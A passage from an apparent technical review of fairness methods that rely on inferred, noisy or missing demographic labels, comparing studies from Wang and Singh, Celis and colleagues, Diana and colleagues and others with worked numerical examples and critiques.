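The studies also use different baselines for success. Wang and Singh mainly test whether a correction with inferred labels is better than none. Ghosh and colleagues also compare it with a correction that uses the reference labels, and check whether any group ends up worse off than before. The equestrian rankings are a success too when compared with no correction, at least on average. The politicians' results are disappointing when compared with a correction that uses true gender, because the best ratio with inferred gender is only about halfway between 0.52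 and the best with true gender.

The size of the original disparity also matters. A ratio of 0.52 leaves much room for improvement, even with many wrong labels. The credit card data started at 0.861 and gained the least from correction. The founders' list shows that correcting nearly fair data can introduce new disparities.

A single ratio between women and men cannot show whom the errors harm. The image model labelled about a third of the women politicians as men, and the study does not report whether the corrections helped or harmed those women. Ghosh and colleagues found the harm to Hispanic men because they measured every group separately.

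Wang and Singh chose 75% because many practical machine learning models have accuracies between 70% and 90%, not because corrections start to work at that level. When they repeated the comparison at 70% and 80%, the loss of fairness changed in proportion to accuracy. Their results support the narrower claim that labels of this quality can be better than no correction when there are two large groups and a substantial original disparity. The corrected classifier may still fall short of a ratio of 0.8, as it always did among the politicians.

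A developer who wants to apply the rule also needs some true labels, because an attribute predictor's accuracy can differ between populations. The gender model that used text and emojis had an overall accuracy of about 81% on people in the gun ownership study and 79% on people in the vaccine study, and a balanced accuracy of 76.5% on the politicians. If the sample of true labels is large enough, the developer can also use it to check directly whether the correction narrows the gap.

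## Image classifiers with groups predicted from the image

In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) try to estimate an attribute predictor's error rates without true labels by comparing several predictors' labels for the same people. One of their two tests uses photographs of faces. The attribute predictor and the audited classifier work from the same image in that test, so the predictor's errors probably depend on the classifier's decisions.

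### Error rates from three predictors

Suppose three predictors label the 10,000 people in the earlier example. Each labels 80% of each group correctly, and their errors are independent within each true group. All three then agree on a person's label with probability 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so they agree on 5,200 people and split two to one on the other 4,800. An auditor who sees only the labels can work backward from the agreement rate. If the error rate is the same in both groups, 52% agreement means that each predictor is right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the answer is 80% if the predictors do better than chance.

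With three predictors, the auditor doesn't have to assume that the error rate is the same in both groups. The three unknowns are the size of group a and the error rate in each group. The auditor counts how many people receive three, two, one or no labels of a. These four counts add up to 10,000, so only three of them can vary freely, which is just enough to determine the unknowns. Two predictors would give only two free counts, so the auditor needs at least three.

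When a predictor's errors depend on the decision, the auditor can correct the measured gap by repeating the calculation separately for people with positive and negative decisions. In one version of the 10,000-person example, the predictor misclassified 1,000 members of b, all with positive decisions, and the measured gap was 0.60 instead of 0.20. If three such predictors made independent errors among people with the same group and decision, the 5,000 people with positive decisions would divide as follows.

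| Labels of a | From true a | From true b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3,000 | 250 | 3,250 |
| Two | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| One | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| None | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The auditor sees only the last column. If the predictors are more accurate than chance, the only solution is 3,000 members of a, all labelled correctly, and 2,000 members of b, half of them mislabelled by each predictor. The same calculation for negative decisions gives 2,000 members of a and 3,000 of b, so the corrected gap is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

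The method therefore allows the predictors' errors to depend on the audited classifier's decisions, but it requires that they not depend on each other, as Egami and Shin's method does, and that all three predictors have the same error rates. If the predictors make the same mistakes, they agree more often and the auditor overestimates their accuracy. For example, if the three 80% accurate predictors all agreed on 73% of people, the auditor would conclude that each was 90% accurate and correct the measured gap of 0.12 to only 0.15. Three copies of the same predictor would always agree, so the auditor would make no correction.

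### Tests on names and faces

Zhu and colleagues used real predictors only in their test on COMPAS, where three predictors inferred race from names with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven classifiers, the measured demographic parity gaps were 41% to 51% too small. Correcting them with error rates estimated once for everyone reduced the shortfall to between 11% and 31%. The remaining shortfall would be expected if all three predictors infer the wrong race from some of the same names. Estimating the error rates separately by decision was less reliable, and for two classifiers it gave a slightly less accurate gap than no correction.

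For the face test, the researchers audited a classifier that predicts whether a person in a CelebA photograph is smiling. They used the annotators' "Male" field as the reference label for gender. A single gender predictor matched that label for 92.55% of photographs, and the researchers flipped some of its labels at random to simulate weaker predictors. For each photograph, they took the second and third gender labels from the two most similar photographs, assuming that all three showed people of the same gender. They tried six face models to measure similarity.

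The table shows the error in the demographic parity gap as a percentage of the true gap. The ranges cover the six face models.

| Accuracy of labels | Uncorrected | Separate error rates by decision | Pooled error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 15% | 5–11% | 10–22% |
| 82% | 7% | 1–11% | 9–21% |
| 76% | 30% | 2–21% | 13–24% |
| 65% | 51% | 10–49% | 11–20% |
| 58% | 78% | 20–117% | 0–9% |

The uncorrected error is smaller at 82% accuracy than at 93%. Judging from the other rows, the original labels overstated the gap by about 15%, so a little random noise happened to bring the estimate closer to the true value. Such an overstatement also indicates that the errors in the original labels were related to the smile classifier's decisions.

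Correction helped most when the labels were poor, but an auditor could not have known which version of the correction to use. With labels that were 82% accurate, correcting with pooled error rates gave a worse result than no correction for all six face models. With labels that were 58% accurate, correcting with separate error rates did worse than no correction for three of the six. The results highlighted in the paper come from the face model FaceNet512, which had the lowest error of the six, 20%, with the 58% accurate labels. For equal opportunity with the original labels, the gap was 3% off without correction and 12% off after correction with pooled error rates and FaceNet512.

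The test also makes the independence assumption easier to meet than it would be in practice. The added noise is random, so it affects similar photographs independently. The gender predictor's own mistakes are probably related across similar photographs, since a woman with short hair may look most like other women with short hair. The paper suggests a chi-squared test on the predictors' labels as a rough check of independence. But any two useful predictors produce correlated labels because both reflect the true group, and the auditor would have to know that group to test whether the errors are related.

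Zhu and colleagues also trained a smile classifier while requiring the estimated gap to be zero. The true gap on test photographs was 0.058 with uncorrected noisy labels, between 0.015 and 0.045 with corrected estimates (depending on the face model), and 0.021 with reference labels. Accuracy was 84% with uncorrected labels, 85% to 86% with corrected estimates and 87% with reference labels.

The paper's title calls weak predictors preferable because they reveal less about individuals. If a company flips each label with probability 0.4, seeing one label changes the odds that a person is a woman by a factor of at most 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. But three independently flipped labels of the same person can change the odds by a factor of up to 3.4, and whoever runs the original predictor still sees its accurate guess.

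### Prediction sets and coverage

Some classifiers return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. A bird classifier might return "waterbird" when it is confident and "waterbird or landbird" when it is not. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. Developers choose a target, such as 90%, and adjust the sets to meet it.

The adjustment uses images with known labels, called the calibration set. In the simplest version, each label's score is one minus the probability the classifier gives it, so a low score means a good fit. The developer finds the threshold at or below which 90% of the correct labels in the calibration set score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label with a score up to that threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. An image with probabilities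 of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, and one with 0.8 and 0.2 gets only the first.

A single threshold guarantees coverage only on average. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, published in November 2026, examines Waterbirds, a collection of bird images in which waterbirds nearly always appear over water in the training data. In one test, the prediction sets contained the correct label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. The classifier often gave the correct label for these birds a probability too low to meet the threshold.

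The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. A group combines the correct label with another attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, one for each type of bird on each background. A new bird's type is unknown, so the system tests each possible label. For a bird on land, it compares the score for "waterbird" with the threshold for waterbirds on land, and the score for "landbird" with the threshold for landbirds on land. With the same classifier, separate thresholds raised the lowest coverage of any group from 51% to 85%.

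This protection makes the sets less informative. For the worst-covered group, the average set size grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, out of two possible.

### Per-group thresholds with predicted groups

The system needs to know each new image's background, or in CelebA its "Male" label, to choose a threshold. The researchers tested whether a predicted attribute could replace the true one. Four pretrained models turned each image into features, a list of numbers describing it, and a simple classifier called a probe predicted the attribute from these features. The probe was trained on true attribute labels, but the researchers used only its predictions to set the thresholds and assign new images to groups. They then measured coverage in the true groups.

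Four models and two data sets gave eight settings, each with three to five ways of training the classifier, for 34 combinations. In 30 of them, using predicted groups instead of true groups changed the lowest group coverage by at most 0.02.

AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random image with the attribute higher than a random image without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

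| Data set | Image model | Probe AUROC | Combinations within 0.02 | Largest difference in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 5 of 5 | 0.012 |
| Waterbirds | DINOv2 | 0.961 | 4 of 5 | 0.024 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 0.964 | 4 of 5 | 0.022 |
| Waterbirds | CLIP | 0.976 | 4 of 5 | 0.051 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 0.962 | 4 of 4 | 0.003 |
| CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 0.993 | 3 of 3 | 0.003 |
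| CelebA | CLIP | 0.999 | 3 of 4 | 0.025 |
| CelebA | DINOv2 | 0.999 | 3 of 3 | 0.013 |

The quality of the probe does not predict where the method fails. On CelebA, the method failed with a probe that had an AUROC of 0.999 but not with one that had 0.962. It also did not fail with the weakest probe, which was on Waterbirds. Three of the four failures missed the limit by 0.005 or less, so some of them may be due to chance. The largest difference, 0.051, is small compared with the 0.345 that per-group thresholds added to coverage in the same setting.

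AUROC is so uninformative partly because it averages over all images, whereas coverage in the worst group can depend on a few. In the CelebA test, where the classifier predicts blond hair, the researchers drew 7,095 examples of blond men from only about 140 different photographs. If the probe misclassified three of these photographs, about 2% of the group would get the wrong threshold.

The direction of the mistake also matters. When the minority has the higher threshold, misplacing a minority member in the majority reduces coverage, while the opposite mistake reduces only precision. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 for waterbirds on land and 0.70 for waterbirds on water, and the classifier gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.10 of being a waterbird. The score of 0.90 is below 0.95, so the set includes the correct label. If the probe mistakes the land for water, the threshold is 0.70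 and the set leaves the correct label out. If the probe mistakes water for land, a waterbird on water gets the higher threshold, which at worst adds an unnecessary label.

Misplaced images in the calibration set complicate this, because they also change the thresholds. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, using true groups for the thresholds and predicted groups for new images lowered the worst group's average coverage from 0.879 to 0.861. Using predicted groups for both raised it to 0.877. With CLIP on CelebA, using predicted groups only for new images did not lower coverage, but using them for the thresholds too lowered it from 0.884 to 0.873.

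The 30 of 34 result comes from a score that adds up the label probabilities, from the most likely label down to the one in question. A variant of this score did equally well. A simpler score, one minus the label's probability, failed nine times instead of four. According to the paper, small changes in the highest probability matter more with the simpler score when the probe puts an image in the wrong group.

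Only the 14 CelebA combinations test a demographic attribute, the annotators' impression of gender, because the Waterbirds half of the evidence concerns backgrounds. The probes were also trained on true labels and were much more accurate than most predictors of race from names. The results do not contradict the larger losses that inferred groups caused in loan decisions. Choosing thresholds by predicted group also means acting on a guess about each individual, which raises the same objections as in lending.

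### Wrong labels and missing labels

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a correction that uses group labels only in training. It splits the features that a neural network computes from an image into two parts. Training pushes information about gender out of the part the classifier uses and into the part it ignores.

The researchers tested how imperfect gender labels in CelebA affect the method by either removing or flipping gender labels at random. The classifier predicted whether annotators had called a person attractive, a label whose frequency differs by 40 percentage points between women and men. The classifier still learned to predict attractiveness from photographs without gender labels, but those photographs did not affect the fairness terms. Average precision, in the last column, measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above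 negative ones.

| Gender labels in training | Demographic parity gap (points) | Share of improvement kept | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 52.8 | – | 84.5 |
| All correct | 18.3 | 100% | 80.4 |
| 10% missing | 21.8 | 90% | 81.0 |
| 30% missing | 28.0 | 72% | 81.4 |
| 50% missing | 36.7 | 47% | 83.3 |
| 70% missing | 46.5 | 18% | 84.4 |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 | 71% | 82.8 |
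| 30% wrong | 53.1 | None | 85.5 |

Removing 30% of the labels preserved almost three quarters of the improvement, but flipping 30% eliminated it. With 30% flipped, the gap was about the same as the 53.4 points the researchers got by shuffling all the labels.

The contrast is larger than we would expect from the attenuation rule alone, because labels with 30% random errors still contain information about gender. This may be partly because the method measures the dependence between features and gender with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which behaves like a squared correlation. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies the covariance between features and gender by 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, and so multiplies the criterion by 0.4² = 0.16. The penalty for using gender information then has less than a sixth of its intended strength, so training puts little pressure on the classifier to stop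 using it.

Shkabrii and colleagues left all the method's settings unchanged, so they did not test a heavier penalty, which a developer who knew the error rate could try. It might help, because Mozannar and colleagues showed that predictions independent of randomly flipped labels are also independent of the true ones. But a heavier penalty would also amplify sampling noise.

The comparison suggests that a developer should sometimes leave uncertain labels blank instead of guessing. Whether this helps depends on the predictor's error rate. In these results, 10% wrong labels did about as much damage as 30% missing ones. If a predictor is wrong for 10% of people, discarding its least certain 30% of labels would therefore gain almost nothing, even if that removed every error. If it is wrong for 30%, using all its labels achieves nothing, while discarding half of them could keep up to 47% of the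 improvement, and less if errors remained in the other half.

This estimate is optimistic because the experiment removed labels at random, whereas a real predictor is uncertain about particular kinds of people. If it left mostly short-haired women unlabelled, the correction would learn about gender from the remaining women and might not work for those with short hair. A similar selection effect distorted the age gap when Claude Haiku declined to label some voters. Leaving uncertain labels blank also doesn't correct confident mistakes, and the experiment did not combine missing labels with wrong ones. A developer could test whether leaving them blank helps by training on a labelled sample, once with all the predictor's labels and once with only the confident ones, then comparing the true gaps.

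### Sex, age and race from chest X-rays

Medical images often come without demographic records, but they can reveal a good deal about the patient. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for language models that write reports on medical images. During training, a small classifier predicts a patient's age group, sex and race from the language model's internal activations, and the language model is trained to make these predictions harder.

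The method needs demographic labels during training, and the paper argues that existing predictors could supply any that are missing. The researchers tested predictors from the software library TorchXRayVision on two collections of chest X-rays that had not been used to train them.

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, AUROC | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| Age, average error | 7.0 years | 6.2 years |
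| Age group, accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Race, AUROC | 0.890 | Not tested |

The results are strongest for predicting sex. Age predictions are less reliable than their average error suggests, because the correction uses three age groups divided at 45 and 65, and an error of a few years can put a patient in the wrong group. On MIMIC-CXR, the predictor put 27% of patients in the wrong age group. That is close to the error rate at which the correction for CelebA stopped working, though the methods differ and real errors are not random flips.

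The AUROC for race does not measure how many patients the predictor would place in the wrong group. One analysis in the paper covers 2,000 test cases, including 1,381 white and 77 Asian patients. If a predictor labelled 5% of the white patients as Asian, it would add 69 people to the Asian group, almost as many as truly belong to it.

Bhosale and colleagues trained on recorded demographic labels rather than these predictions, and removed every record with missing demographic data. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest difference between age groups in a score for correct clinical content was 5.6 points with their correction, compared with 20.0 points for a similar medical model. The difference between racial groups was also smaller on this score (3.5 versus 6.2 points), but it was larger on another measure of report quality (10.0 versus 8.0 points). They say that predictors can effectively solve the problem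 of missing labels, but they tested only how accurate the predictions are, not whether the correction still works when trained on them.

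## Methods built for noisy or missing attributes, compared with ordinary ones

Ordinary corrections treat inferred group labels as true. Several newer methods instead account for labelling errors during training, and some use no group labels.

### Rewriting the constraint with known error rates

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, give an extreme example of how an ordinary constraint can fail. A classifier approves everyone in group a and nobody in group b. If a has 2,000 members, b has 1,000, and a third of each group carries the wrong label, the approval rate is 80% in inferred group a and 50% in inferred group b. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.625, although the ratio for the true groups is zero.

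Their method estimates the rates of the true groups from the noisy counts and constrains those estimates. Let g(a) and g(b) be the shares of true groups a and b that the attribute predictor misplaces. The estimated rate of positive decisions in true group a is

r(a) = {[1 − g(b)] · P(Ŷ = 1, Â = a) − g(b) · P(Ŷ = 1, Â = b)} / {[1 − g(b)] · P(Â = a) − g(b) · P(Â = b)}

The formula for r(b) swaps a and b. Training then looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies

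min{r(a), r(b)} ≥ (τ − δ) · max{r(a), r(b)}

Here τ is the target ratio, such as 0.8, and δ is a small margin for sampling error. A further constraint requires a minimum number of positive decisions in each group, because a ratio of very small numbers is unreliable.

In the 10,000-person example, the measured rates are 0.56 and 0.44, a ratio of 0.79. The formula gives r(a) = (0.8 × 2,800 − 0.2 × 2,200) / (0.8 × 5,000 − 0.2 × 5,000) = 0.60 and r(b) = 0.40, so the constraint uses the true ratio of 0.67.

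For two groups and a limit on the difference in rates, the rewritten constraint has the same effect as the tightened target of Lamy and colleagues. It also works for more than two groups, using the inverse of the table of error rates, and can equalise measures such as the false discovery rate, the share of positive decisions that are wrong. A developer cannot calculate a tightened target for that measure in advance, because the classifier's own decisions determine which people the measure covers.

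Celis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the classifier's true ratio is at least τ − 3δ. They also prove that it fits the training data at least as well as the best classifier that meets the target on the true groups. But with 20% errors and a margin of 0.05, the proof's constants imply a sample of billions of people, so the experiments are more useful evidence.

The researchers flipped group labels at random in the Adult and COMPAS data and gave the method the correct error rates. In the Adult data, they mislabelled the sex of 30% of women and 10% of men. For COMPAS, which had three racial groups, the table gives the ratio for the group with the lowest rate.

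| Training | Adult, sex: accuracy | Adult, sex: ratio | COMPAS, race: accuracy | COMPAS, race: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80% | 0.31 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Ordinary constraint, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.68 | 58% | 0.86 |
| Rewritten constraint, target 0.7 | 77% | 0.74 | 66% | 0.73 |
| Rewritten constraint, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 | 55% | 0.91 |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy on the Adult data as small, but only 24% of people in these data have high incomes, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would also be right 76% of the time. On COMPAS, a classifier that gave everyone the same prediction would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 55% for the rewritten constraint with the strict target. With the looser target, it kept nearly all its accuracy there, but the ratio improved only from 0.66 to 0.73.

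The advantage over the ordinary constraint is also hard to interpret. The ordinary constraint was set to a ratio of 0.9 between the noisy groups but reached only 0.68. Wrong labels can't explain this gap, because the researchers measured fairness on noisy test groups too. More likely, the optimisation often failed to meet the constraint, since the results varied greatly between repetitions. Because the test groups were noisy, the experiment also did not directly test fairness between the true groups.

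### When the error rates are wrong

If the predictor in the 10,000-person example misplaces 20% of each group but the developer assumes 10%, the formula gives rates of 0.575 and 0.425. The estimated gap is then 15 points instead of the true 20, so the constraint is too lenient. If the developer assumes 30%, the estimated gap is 30 points, and training reduces accuracy to correct a disparity larger than the true one.

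Celis and colleagues prove that when their method is given the wrong error rates, the fairness it guarantees falls by an amount at most proportional to the mistake. In their test, the true error rate was 30% in both groups and the target ratio was 0.9. The method came close to the target with the correct rate and still averaged about 0.80 with a rate below 15%.

If errors in the recorded attribute are random, eliminating the measured gap between groups also eliminates the true gap, so the rates of those errors matter only when the target allows some difference between the groups.

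A more serious problem is that the formula assumes errors in the attribute don't depend on the outcome. The paper leaves errors that depend on a person's other data to future work, and mentions inferred attributes as an example. Developers who use an attribute predictor will usually have errors of this kind.

### Guarding against every plausible grouping

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* does not assume independence. Its simpler method requires a fairness constraint to hold for every population close enough to the inferred group:

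largest value of [P(Ŷ = 1 in Q) − P(Ŷ = 1)] over all populations Q within distance γ of the inferred group ≤ tolerance

The distance is roughly the share of the group that would have to be replaced to turn it into Q. If the inferred and true groups are the same size, γ need not exceed the share of the true group that the predictor assigns to other groups.

In the 10,000-person example γ is 0.2, so if an inferred group has an approval rate of 50%, the true group's rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. For demographic parity, the method therefore cannot guarantee a deviation of less than 20 points from the overall rate unless everyone gets the same decision. By the paper's theorem, an ordinary correction that equalizes the inferred groups' rates already provides the same 20-point guarantee.

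The second method, soft group assignment, uses more detailed information. The developer estimates what share of each inferred group belongs to each true group, which requires only a small sample with both labels. People placed in the wrong group could be divided between approvals and rejections in many ways, and training guards against every division that fits these shares. This is less cautious than the first method when the errors run mainly in one direction. The inferred groups can also be different categories from the true ones. For example, a developer could use country of residence to protect groups defined by the language people speak at home.

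The version of soft group assignment that provably finds the best solution is often too slow to run, and the practical version lacks that guarantee. When Celis and colleagues tested the practical version on the Adult data with sex as the attribute, it classified 70% of people correctly, fewer than it would have by predicting a low income for everyone.

### Training the predictor for later use

Another option is to change the attribute predictor itself. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) considers a setting where one team has group labels and trains a predictor, which other teams without those labels use to train fair classifiers. The predictor gives each person a number ẑ for each group. It works as long as it gives the right group averages for every classifier the other teams might train, even if it identifies individuals poorly.

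Let z be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. For equal error rates, the condition is

|E[z · 1{Ŷ ≠ Y}] / E[z] − E[ẑ · 1{Ŷ ≠ Y}] / E[ẑ]| ≤ α, for every classifier in the chosen family

The first fraction is the group's true error rate, and the second is the error rate computed with the predictor's numbers. If the predictor gets the group's overall size right, the condition means that the predictor's errors, z − ẑ, average out among the people the classifier misjudges. This is multiaccuracy applied to the attribute predictor, whereas Bharti and colleagues required it of a risk model. A classifier that equalises the computed error rates then has true error rates within 2α of each other. For demographic parity, the formula uses positive decisions instead of errors.

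Suppose the later classifiers use only an applicant's neighbourhood, and 70% of Northside's 1,000 residents and 30% of Southside's 1,000 belong to group a. The predictor gives everyone in Northside a 0.7 probability of belonging to a, and everyone in Southside 0.3. If a lender approves all of Northside and none of Southside, the computed approval rate for a is 700 / 1,000, or 70%, which is the true rate. Hard labels would give 100%, because they would put everyone in Northside in a. But if the lender also uses income, and members of a in Northside earn more than other residents there, 0.7 is too low for the well-paid applicants whom the lender approves, so the predictor has to use income too.

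Training is a game between two programs, an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor searches for the classifier whose group error rate the predictor estimates least accurately, and adds a penalty for that mistake. The learner then refits the predictor to keep its squared error and the penalties low. The final predictor is the average of the predictors from all rounds.

Diana and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on census survey data from New York State, using linear predictors and linear classifiers. They compared it with true labels, an ordinary linear regression that predicts group membership, and hard labels from a logistic regression. One task was to predict whether each of 101,270 people earned more than $50,000, with equal error rates between groups.

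For age, the multiaccurate predictor did almost as well as true labels. Both could bring the difference in error rates close to zero, while regression and hard labels did not reduce it below about 1 percentage point. But closing the gap raised the overall error rate from about 25% to almost 29%, even with true labels.

For race, the gap was about 0.3 points larger with the multiaccurate predictor than with true labels, and the overall error rate was about 1 point higher. Ordinary regression performed nearly as well. Hard labels lowered accuracy by at least another point for the same gap. For sex, the smallest gap with the multiaccurate predictor was 0.7 points larger than with true labels. Hard labels gave a smaller gap in the training data but clearly lowered accuracy.

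The plain regression's strong results suggest that much of the benefit comes from keeping probabilities instead of turning them into hard labels. The special training helped noticeably for age, but on some of the other tasks it failed to make the classifiers fair. The researchers could detect each failure from the training data.

The guarantee covers only the family of classifiers that the first team anticipated. The populations must also match, and for error-based measures, the first team needs outcomes from similar tasks. A later team without group labels might not notice if one of these conditions failed.

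### Substitute groups that do not predict the attribute

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, used a cruder method. They replaced the true groups with other groups that the developer can observe, without trying to predict anyone's true group. After training a classifier, they added a constant to each substitute group's scores to make the results fairer between those groups.

Their main fairness measure was accurate coverage, which requires each group's share of positive predictions to match its share of positive outcomes. The table gives the average error on test data for the true groups, in percentage points.

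| True groups | Substitute groups | No correction | Correction by substitute groups | Correction by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium and large businesses | Number of customer photos | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| About 500 content providers | 100 classes of provider size | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| Race (Adult data) | Gender | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Gender (Adult data) | Race | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
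| 16 world regions | Whether a business is a chain | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |

Using gender made coverage fairer across racial groups almost as well as using race did, which surprised the researchers. This may be because the original classifier predicted too many or too few high incomes overall, and correcting that would improve coverage for almost any grouping.

However, fixing an overall excess or shortage does not achieve equal opportunity. On this measure, correcting by gender reduced the error between racial groups only from 8.66 to 8.53, while correcting by race reduced it to 4.71. Gupta and colleagues also warn that unsuitable substitute groups can make a classifier less accurate and less fair. A developer who has some true labels can use the multiaccuracy condition to test for this beforehand.

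### Fourteen classifiers on the same data

In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues compared ordinary methods with those built for noisy or missing attributes. The four tasks were to predict public health insurance and employment in Californian census data, admission to law school, and whether diabetes patients would return to hospital. The researchers randomly flipped the recorded sex of 10% to 90% of people, repeated each test ten times, and measured fairness using true sex.

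| Type of method | Methods | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Logistic regression, random forest | Accurate, but fairness changed with label noise on three data sets |
| Ordinary, labels only in training | Reweighting, exponentiated gradient reduction, grid search, adversarial debiasing, learned fair representation | Reweighting and exponentiated gradient did consistently well; learned fair representation was inaccurate |
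| Ordinary, labels at test time | Calibrated equalized odds, reject option | Least fair even without label noise |
| Noise-tolerant | Distributionally robust method with a limit on label noise, soft group assignment, the two-step method of Mozannar and colleagues | The two-step method did consistently well; the other two were inaccurate |
| No group labels | Adversarially reweighted learning, distributionally robust optimisation | Reweighted learning did consistently well; the other was inaccurate on two data sets |

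Adversarially reweighted learning trains a second model to use people's outcomes and data other than the protected attribute to find groups for whom the classifier makes many errors. It then gives those people more weight in the classifier's training. On three of the four data sets, it was about as fair without using sex as the methods that used it. On the employment data, it left a gap between women and men.

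Soft group assignment was inaccurate and unstable. The distributionally robust method was stable under label noise but had low accuracy, as one would expect of a method that protects against very unfavourable groupings. The study left out the rewritten constraint because its published code didn't support the fairness measure.

The good results for reweighting and exponentiated gradient seem to conflict with Wang and Singh's finding that both became less effective as labels became less accurate. But recorded sex carries no information when half of the labels are flipped, so the methods that stayed fair at that level must have done so for another reason. One possible reason is that the finished classifiers did not use sex as an input, whereas the two uncorrected classifiers did.

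The tasks were also fairly easy, since the uncorrected classifiers were already close to fair on the law school and diabetes data. The fairness measure averages the differences in true positive and false positive rates, so opposite differences can cancel out. If women's true positive rate were 10 points higher than men's and their false positive rate 10 points lower, the measure would be zero. The study is therefore good evidence that special methods can perform worse than simple ones, but weaker evidence that simple ones can close a large gap when the labels are poor.

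### Removing what a text has in common with its author's profile

Reweighted learning uses the classifier's errors to identify disadvantaged groups. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (June 2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues instead look for signs of identity in what people write about themselves. They used answers and user profiles from four Stack Exchange sites. The classifier predicted from an answer's text whether it had received a high score.

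A language model turns each answer and its writer's self-description into two vectors. The method uses the covariance between the answer vectors and the self-description vectors to find the directions in the answer vectors most closely related to the self-descriptions. It removes 50 of these directions and trains the classifier on what remains. This single removal covers every attribute that the self-descriptions reflect.

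The researchers compared this with an earlier method that finds the directions from group labels. The table shows differences in true positive rates between groups, in percentage points, averaged over three language models. The measure covers both high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Reputation measures a user's standing on the site, and engagement measures their activity.

| Attribute | Stack Overflow: none / labels / profiles | English: none / labels / profiles |
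|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 / 2.0 / 1.3 | 9.9 / 9.1 / 6.2 |
| Gender | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.5 | 9.9 / 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Country | 11.5 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 10.1 / 9.8 / 9.4 |
| Reputation | 8.6 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 9.8 / 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Engagement | 7.7 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 9.6 / 3.6 / 6.5 |

Across all four sites and five attributes, removal based on profiles left a smaller gap than removal based on labels in 13 of 20 comparisons, a larger one in five, and the same gap in two. But the resulting classifier was less accurate in all 20. Compared with no correction, removal based on profiles reduced accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Guessing would be right half of the time, so this can be a large share of the classifier's advantage over guessing. For country on the Mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%, a loss of more than a third of that advantage.

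The comparison also favours the profiles because the label-based method removed far fewer directions, and removing more can reduce a gap further while lowering accuracy. Removing 50 random directions had little effect, so the profiles identify relevant information. However, the results in the table do not show that they are a better guide than labels.

Shao and colleagues caution that display name and country are only proxies for demographic attributes. The display-name groups are clusters of similar names, and the country comes from whatever users entered as their location. They also infer gender by matching display names to lists of baby names from England and Wales. The results therefore provide little evidence about fairness between groups based on self-reported attributes.

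### What the methods require, and when an ordinary one is enough

| Method | What the developer needs | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten constraint | Error rates of the attribute predictor for each group | Wrong if errors depend on decisions; low accuracy with strict targets |
| Robust optimisation | A limit on the errors, or the make-up of each inferred group | Low accuracy |
| Multiaccurate predictor | True labels from a matching population, and the type of classifier that later teams will train | Hidden failure if the population or the task changes |
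| Reweighted learning | No group labels for training | May not help the group in question |
| Removal based on profiles | Self-descriptions that reflect the attribute | Some loss of accuracy; effect varies by attribute |

An ordinary method is enough if it can make the classifier's decisions equal across the inferred groups, the labelling errors are outcome-independent, and the system doesn't need labels at test time. If the developer allows a small gap, a stricter target can replace a rewritten constraint. In the 10,000-person example, training for a measured ratio of 0.94 would give a true ratio of 0.9. Calculating that target requires the same error rates as rewriting the constraint. A method built for noisy attributes is more useful when there are several groups with different error rates, or when the fairness measure depends on the classifier's own decisions.

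If the errors depend on the decisions, neither the stricter target nor the rewritten constraint is reliable. Robust optimisation still protects the true groups, but it may lose so much accuracy that the classifier becomes useless. A multiaccurate predictor is more promising because it is trained specifically to find errors that would distort a later correction. Ordinary regression probabilities are also worth trying if a developer has enough true labels to build such a predictor, since they were often nearly as good in the tests by Diana and colleagues.

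Methods that train without group labels still require them for evaluation. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a developer needs demographic data to check whether reweighted learning has made a classifier fair, and to check again after release, because the people it classifies may change.
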